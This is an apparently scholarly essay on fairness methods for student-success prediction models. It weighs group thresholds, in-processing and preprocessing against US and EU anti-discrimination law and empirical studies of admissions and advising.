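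A college could argue that its thresholds harmed nobody. The student in A with a score of 0.4 would also have failed under the single threshold, so considering race did not cause that result. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1993, in a case about city contracts in Jacksonville, Florida, that having to compete on unequal terms is itself an injury, even for someone who would have lost anyway. If places are limited, each additional student from B who passes also takes a place from someone else.

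### The same act, less visible

Critics can reply that a training constraint and group thresholds are the same act. Zeng and colleagues showed that the best methods at all three stages have the same target rule when the group label is available. A developer who picks the training penalty to produce a particular racial result has decided to favour one group, just as a college does when it moves the threshold by hand, though the developer's decision is harder to see.

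Some of Bent's arguments support this criticism. Bent compares a group constraint to trying one neutral selection method after another until the racial ratio is acceptable, and admits that this invites comparison with quotas. Bent also suggests that courts may tolerate group constraints because these constraints create no easily identifiable victims. The lack of such victims is a reason to expect less social conflict, but it doesn't show that anyone is treated more equally.

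Kim doesn't think courts can decide a case based only on whether a developer used race in training or in prediction, either. A developer who used race in training to find features that exclude Black applicants would break the law even if the finished model didn't take race as an input. When the purpose is to reduce bias, Kim would look at the reasons for each change. Removing a feature because the data are unreliable is easy to defend, but automatically removing features until the groups' results match is riskier.

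The best answer to the critics is that the form of a policy often matters in American law. Texas may admit the top tenth of each high school class to increase diversity, but it may not reserve places by race to get the same student body. A group-blind model likewise applies one rule to everyone. This answer fails if the model uses the group label as an input, because two students with otherwise identical records can then get different predictions.

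No American court appears to have ruled on any of these four acts in a prediction model, so lawyers can only reason by analogy. In 2022, Kim found no case directly on the issue, and the later school cases concern admissions rules, not trained models.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can also train many ordinary models and, among those that are about equally accurate, choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. The developer uses race to compare models, but the chosen model need not use it to score anyone. Employment law gives some reason to do this. If a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a group, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary. Even then, the plaintiffs can win if the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs.

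Raghavan and Kim report in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that very few plaintiffs have won by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed. But they cite research showing that models with similar accuracy can have very different disparities, which gives employers more alternatives to consider. Bent warns that a less accurate model might not count as an alternative that serves the employer equally well.

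Raghavan and Kim describe a version of this search that hiring companies already use. Developers test a model for differences in selection rates, remove features that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Many try to meet the 80% rule, but courts don't treat it as a legal definition of discrimination. A model that picks people at random would meet it, and a company can get its own model to pass by choosing favourable test data. Raghavan and Kim would also require companies to report how accurate the model is for each group and whether the same score means the same thing in each.

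These legal tests compare selection rates, while equalized odds compares error rates. An employer cannot calculate full error rates for a model in use because it never learns how rejected applicants would have done, but it can estimate them from past records during development. Equalizing error rates sometimes also satisfies a selection-rate test. Among the two hundred students, thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B raise B's selection rate from 43% of A's to 86%, which meets the 80% rule.

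Choosing among ordinary models is probably legally safer than setting group thresholds, but it lost much more precision in Lamba and colleagues' experiments. Colleges also have less legal reason than employers to search for such a model, because the Education Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules in July 2026, while Title VII still includes it.

### European Union law

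EU law lets member states adopt positive action, which includes measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to traits such as sex or ethnic origin. The Court of Justice has limited positive action in cases about sex and employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer consider reasons to choose a particular man. An automatic group threshold looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Many systems used in education count as high-risk. Providers may use sensitive data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not work, and they must delete it once they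 have corrected the bias. A developer may therefore use ethnic origin to correct a model, but the Act does not authorize treating applicants differently. The duty to delete the data is also hard to reconcile with group thresholds, because applying them requires knowing each new applicant's group.

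## How the objections apply in college admissions and student support

Gándara and colleagues wrote that educators are less likely to use post-processing because it changes a prediction after training. Whether that is a good reason to avoid it depends on how the prediction is used. A college can use students' predicted chances of graduating to decide whom to admit or whom an adviser should call. A correction that raises a student's predicted chance can help that student get admitted but make an adviser less likely to call.

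### Two scoring tools meant to reduce inequality

Gándara and colleagues cite only Hirschman and Bosk's article for this claim, and that article does not examine how schools or colleges choose fairness methods. Hirschman and Bosk explain why the child welfare tool survived and Michigan's points system did not, although the users of both hoped to reduce racial inequality.

The child welfare tool is a checklist that agencies in more than 30 American states use to predict whether a family will abuse or neglect a child again. Its designers used past cases to set the points for each risk factor and left race out. But the checklist counts earlier complaints, unemployment and homelessness, all of which partly reflect racial and economic inequality. Hirschman and Bosk found only two independent evaluations of its effect on racial gaps. Both concluded that it classified families' risk more accurately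 but did not reduce the overrepresentation of minorities. The checklist has met almost no political opposition, because its supporters can defend it as an accurate prediction.

The University of Michigan chose its 20-point admissions bonus to enrol a more diverse class, and its admissions points did not predict any outcome. By 2002, almost 10% of its entering students were Black. *Dequantifying diversity* (Hirschman, Berrey and Rose-Greenland, 2016) traces how Michigan gave up scoring after the Supreme Court's ruling and began to review whole applications. The new system needed 60% more admissions staff, and Black students' share of the entering class fell to 6% in 2004.

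Post-processing has features of both tools. A college can defend the score as an accurate prediction, but a racial threshold resembles Michigan's points. Michigan itself used racial thresholds in the 1980s and early 1990s, when it decided admissions from grids of grades and test scores and had a separate grid with lower cut-offs for minority applicants. An activist obtained the grids in 1995 through a freedom of information request, and conservative lawyers chose Michigan for their lawsuits partly because its numbers were so clear.

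This history supports the claim that racial thresholds are controversial in admissions, but it is much weaker evidence about other uses. Hirschman and Bosk's criticism of the child welfare checklist is an argument against leaving a prediction uncorrected. In a research brief on their article, the Institute for Gender and the Economy concludes that tools that address group identity directly will probably reduce inequality more than neutral ones, but may not last unless they are explained to the public.

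### The study that left post-processing out

Gándara and colleagues used the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, a survey that followed tenth graders across the United States for a decade. Their dataset had 15,244 students and 27 predictors, including grades, family background, race and features of each student's high school. The models predicted whether students who attended a four-year college had earned a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation.

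They trained four common types of model on 80% of the students, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. In the main analysis, they dropped students with missing data. Average accuracy was 77% and did not differ significantly between the types of model. The errors of one type, the random forest, differed greatly by race.

| Group | Share who graduated | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to graduate |
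|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% |

Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, and Black graduates were more likely than White graduates to be predicted to fail. But overall accuracy, calculated from the table, was about 75% for Black students, 76% for Hispanic and Asian students, and 73% for White students. The random forest predicted that 84% of White students would graduate, far more than did, and that 60% of Black students would, which was close to the actual rate. Most of its errors for White students were predictions that they would graduate when they did not.

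Group-specific thresholds could narrow these gaps but would make some other predictions worse. A college could cut the share of Black graduates predicted to fail from 19% to 12% by lowering the threshold for Black students. This would correct about 39 predictions for every 1,000 Black students. If the scores are right on average, it would also create at least as many new errors, because students just below a threshold of 0.5 graduate less than half the time. Exact equalized odds would be harder to reach because the forest distinguished graduates from non-graduates better among Black and Hispanic students than among White students. Equalizing them exactly would probably require deliberately making some predictions for Black and Hispanic students worse.

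The study tested two preprocessing methods, reweighing and the disparate impact remover, and two in-processing methods, Agarwal and colleagues' reduction and the meta fair classifier. Reweighing barely helped with the random forest but did better with linear models. The disparate impact remover reduced the gaps for Black students in particular. Agarwal and colleagues' reduction narrowed the gaps most, on all four fairness measures, but no method closed them. Every method except the meta fair classifier lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

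In-processing therefore did better than preprocessing on these data, but the study does not show how post-processing compares. Gándara and colleagues also had to combine students into two groups for each method, with White and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other, but they measured the gaps for each racial group separately. Some of the remaining gaps may come from this grouping. Cruz and Hardt's thresholds avoid the problem because they can handle four racial groups at once.

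### A gain in accuracy that needs explaining

The meta fair classifier raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, to between 87% and 94%. Adding a fairness requirement cannot make the best possible model more accurate on the same data. It can improve a poor model, but four types of tuned model had all reached about 77% with the same predictors.

The comparison may have changed the underlying model along with the fairness method, which is the error Cruz and Hardt warned about. The version of the meta fair classifier in IBM's AIF360 toolkit estimates the outcome itself and does not start from a random forest. But to explain the result, its model would have to be far better than all four others, which is unlikely with 27 ordinary survey variables. A difference in how the researchers prepared or tested the data is at least as plausible.

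Unprocessing both the meta fair classifier and the random forest would help settle this. If the meta fair classifier still led by ten points, its advantage would come from its scores, and a college could apply group-specific thresholds to those scores too.

Gándara and colleagues describe the meta fair classifier, the most accurate method they tested, as a secondary model that adjusts the predictions of a primary one. If it worked that way in their study, it was closer to post-processing, which they had ruled out, than to in-processing.

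### Tests of post-processing on student data

Other researchers have tested post-processing on student records, with conflicting results. The most favourable comparison is *A Comparison of Bias Mitigation Techniques for Educational Classification Tasks*, which predicted dropout from a national survey of American high school students. It tested three preprocessing methods and one post-processing method, which changes predictions close to the threshold according to the student's group. Raftopoulos, Davrazos and Kotsiantis (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness Strategies in Educational Data Mining*, report that the post-processing method was the most balanced of the four because it reduced bias moderately and kept the model's original performance. That comparison used only decision trees and no in-processing method.

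Raftopoulos and colleagues compared all three stages on three student datasets. They found that preprocessing often gave a balanced compromise, particularly a method that re-encodes the data to hide group membership, and that the other two stages had their own advantages and limitations. In Cruz and Hardt's census results, by contrast, a method of the same kind reached small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy.

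The least favourable evidence comes from Stinar and Bosch's *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models* (2022). They predicted whether Texas students would pass the state's standardized tests, and applied two preprocessing and two post-processing methods to three types of model. They measured performance by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | No correction | Disparate impact remover | Reweighing | Equalized odds post-processing | Calibrated equalized odds post-processing |
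|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 0.483 |
| Random forest | 0.623 | 0.512 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.472 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 0.623 | 0.528 | 0.518 | 0.436 | 0.445 |

Every post-processed model did worse than guessing, but the fairness results suggest that something went wrong in the experiment. Equalized odds post-processing should narrow the gaps in true and false positive rates, yet the average of the two gaps grew from 0.12 to 0.32 for logistic regression and from 0.64 to 0.77 for the random forest.

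The data were also poorly suited to the task because they recorded at most one demographic characteristic per student, so a student listed as female had no recorded race. After the disparate impact remover ran, some students had moved from the "female" group to the "Asian" group. The untreated models predicted poorly, and reweighing produced the smallest gaps for both tree-based models only by bringing them close to guessing, which treats every group alike. The study is therefore weak evidence against any of the methods.

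Stinar and Bosch also object on principle that post-processing changes whether a student counts as passing, which can hide that some groups have been taught less well. That concern is stronger for a test result than for a forecast, which does not record what a student has learned, although a corrected forecast can still mislead an adviser.

Preprocessing can be unstable on student data too. Lin and Stinar, in *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* (2026), tested four preprocessing methods on four datasets of 145 to 714 students. In a dataset of mathematics grades, reweighing cut the gap between men's and women's predicted pass rates from 27 points to 4 and slightly raised the AUROC. In the smallest dataset, it lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.60. The disparate impact remover raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.89 in a physics course and lowered it from 0.58 to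 0.44 in mathematics. Because the results vary this much, a single small dataset can reveal little about which method is best.

### Adjusting scores instead of decisions

Advisers often want a score, not only a yes or no. *A Fair Post-Processing Method based on the MADD Metric* (2024) adjusts the scores themselves. MADD (Model Absolute Density Distance) adds up the differences between the two groups' shares at each score, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Among the two hundred students, 10% of A and 40% of B have a score of 0.2, a difference of 0.3. The differences at the other three scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the MADD is 0.8.

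The method moves each group's scores towards the distribution for all students together, while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. The analyst chooses how far to move them. Moving the two hundred students' scores all the way puts 25 students from each group at each score. Fifty students in each group then pass a threshold of 0.5, and accuracy is 66%, the best possible with equal selection rates. But the scores of 20 students in B rise from 0.4 to 0.6, though only 40% of them will graduate, so an adviser who takes the new scores literally will overestimate their chances.

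On 4,740 students in one Open University course, with gender as the protected attribute, the method shrank the distance substantially and raised the error rate by only about 1%. In a simulation where the groups' scores were further apart, it cut the distance by about 90% but lowered accuracy by about 8%. The study did not compare the method with preprocessing or in-processing.

Verger, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, give two reasons for choosing post-processing in education. First, it works even when the college cannot see inside the model. Second, they cite research, including their own, that found no direct link between bias in the data and bias in the predictions, so cleaning the data would not guarantee fair results. They measure fairness without recorded outcomes because they think those outcomes may reflect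 past bias.

McConvey and colleagues found that having access only to a model's outputs can also mislead a college. They tested six post-processing methods on the records of 168,550 students starting at a college in Ontario, Canada. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a similar one and let the methods change only its outputs. They fitted each method on one part of the data and measured the results by age, gender and residency on a separate part covering 42,138 students.

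The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of them helped groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students, for example, are the smaller group at this college, but the model gave them the highest predicted success rates. McConvey and colleagues call the result "fairness theatre" because the measures on a college's dashboard can improve while some groups of students face at least as many errors as before.

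This is a serious warning about how institutions apply post-processing, but a poor test of how well it could work. The method that set a threshold for each group aimed to predict success for half of every group, whatever share of the group succeeded. Cruz and Hardt's thresholds would start from the measured error rates and would not require guessing who is disadvantaged. Very small groups would remain a problem for any method. For example, the data combined students with missing, undisclosed or non-binary gender into one category of 154 people, only about 40 of whom would be in the test set.

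### Choosing whom to admit

Suppose the 200 students are applicants for 100 places at a selective college. The single threshold of 0.5 fills the class exactly, with 70 students from A and 30 from B. Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 would admit 130 students, so the college would have to reject more of A's students.

To equalize the true positive rates while still admitting 100 students, the college would admit about 17 of B's students with a score of 0.4 in place of about 17 of A's students with a score of 0.6, choosing them by lottery. It would then admit two thirds of the future graduates in each group. The number of admitted students who graduate would fall from 70 to about 67.

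Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan defended this kind of adjustment in 2018. They argued that a college that wants both good grades and a diverse class should first predict each applicant's performance as accurately as it can, using race if that helps. They said it should then admit the highest-scoring applicants within each group, with a lower cut-off for the group it wants to admit more of, without adjusting the predictions themselves.

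In data from a national survey of American students, a model that used race chose students with better college grades than a model that ignored it, for any given share of Black students in the admitted class. Much of the gain came from ranking Black applicants more accurately against one another, because a race-blind model makes the same prediction for everyone with the same record. This is a strong case for post-processing, but American colleges can no longer act on it, since *SFFA* rules out considering race either in predicting grades or in choosing whom to admit.

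In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (2024), Lee, Harvey and colleagues estimated how removing race and ethnicity from a model changes its ranking of college applicants. Their data covered 59,833 applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained the model on three years of admissions decisions and used it to rank the 15,540 applicants of the fourth year. The top fifth, about 3,100 people, formed the pool that the admissions office would read first. The researchers then removed race and ethnicity from the model and ranked everyone again.

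| | With race | Without race | Without any feature applicants can't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities in the top pool | 53% | 20% | 15% |
| Low-income applicants in the top pool | 31% | 26% | 16% |
| First-generation applicants in the top pool | 27% | 26% | 11% |
| Top pool whom the university had admitted or waitlisted | 47% | 49% | 46% |

Removing race cut the number of underrepresented minority applicants in the top pool from about 1,650 to about 620, though their share of the pool was still above their 16% share of all applicants. The pool's average test score rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT.

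The title's claim about merit needs some care because the model predicted whom the university would admit, and the university could still consider race in all four years. Some of the weight the model gave race therefore reflected the university's own preference. The results show that this preference had little effect on the pool's test scores, but they do not show whether race helps predict who will do well at college, which Kleinberg and the three economists tested.

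Lee and colleagues also trained each version of the model 1,000 times on resampled data to see how often chance determined an applicant's result. With race included, 9% of applicants reached the top fifth almost every time, and 31% moved in or out of it depending on the sample. Without race, the figures were 5% and 42%. An ordinary ranking model already decides many cases by something close to luck, and applicants can't see it, so chance is not unique to the lotteries that critics of post-processing object to.

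In August 2023, in response to *SFFA*, the Common App, an application form that about a thousand colleges use, began letting them hide applicants' answers about race. Lee and colleagues write that ranking methods that need demographic data will no longer be feasible in admissions. This supports the critics' claim about usability, but only in admissions, and the limitation applies equally to in-processing models that take race as an input.

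Early enrolment figures after the ruling varied. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 5% of the class entering in 2024 was Black, compared with about 13% in earlier years, while Yale reported no change at 14%. Correcting a ranking might have changed these results less than the top-pool figures suggest, because the ranking in Lee and colleagues' study only sets the order in which officers read files. Lee and colleagues assume, but could not measure, that applicants whose files officers read later have a lower chance of admission.

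### Choosing whom to help

In student support, wrongly predicting that a student will fail can benefit the student, because the prediction may bring an adviser's help. Gándara and colleagues note that a model that makes this error for Black and Hispanic students could direct more resources to them. It could also encourage staff to see them as likely to fail.

Suppose the college has already admitted the 200 students and can offer advising to 100 of them. Choosing those with scores below 0.5 helps 30 students in A and 70 in B, including 20 of A's 40 future dropouts and 50 of B's 60. If the college then applies the correction from the admissions example, the 17 students in B who gained a place there lose their advising, because the model now predicts that they will graduate. The advising goes instead to 17 students in A with better prospects. About 10 of the 17 in B will drop out. The correction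 equalizes the groups' error rates but moves help away from the group with more dropouts.

Flags can also harm students. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite case of a student who is managing well but is flagged largely because of her postcode, her funding source and being the first in her family to attend college. The flag takes up an adviser's time, and the student may take it as a sign that she doesn't belong. If flags mainly stigmatize students, the correction in the example helps the 17 students in B. The college therefore needs to know how flags affect students before it can decide which errors to equalize.

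Some of the best evidence comes from Wisconsin, where the Dropout Early Warning System gives public school students a risk score, using race as one input. The news outlet The Markup reported in 2023 that when the system predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, and that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. A threshold adjustment could reduce this disparity.

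It is much less clear whether the adjustment would have changed what students received. The computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied nearly a decade of the system's data and found that it ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. To estimate the effect of the warning, they compared students just above and just below the cut-off for high risk. The warning may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

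The comparison matters for post-processing because a threshold adjustment also moves a student from one side of a cut-off to the other. In Wisconsin, an adjustment would have changed the label on a student's record and, at best, slightly changed their chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues also found that targeting help by school and district could work as well as using individual scores. McConvey and colleagues point out that this approach avoids explicit use of race and gender.

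The Markup reported in 2021 that several large universities used race as a predictor in risk models that the education company EAB supplied for student support. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the model labelled Black women high risk 2.8 times as often as white women, and Black men 3.9 times as often as white men. Texas A&M University removed race from its model soon after the report, two years before *SFFA*.

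Removing race as an input probably changed little. Gándara and colleagues cite a study of a large research university in which leaving out protected attributes made dropout predictions no less accurate, and most of the racial gap remained. A study of Virginia's community colleges found that leaving out such attributes changed accuracy by less than 1%. A college that wants to narrow the gap would have to adjust the predictions or the training, and *SFFA* and later federal guidance have made it legally riskier to do so by race.

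A college can often expand student support, an option it lacks in admissions. Text messages and invitations to tutoring sessions cost little, so the college could contact everyone with a score of 0.6 or lower, without considering their group. Among the two hundred students, this would raise the number contacted from 100 to 150 and reach 80% of A's future dropouts and 97% of B's. The gap between the groups would shrink from 33 percentage points to 17, and nobody who would have received help would lose it.
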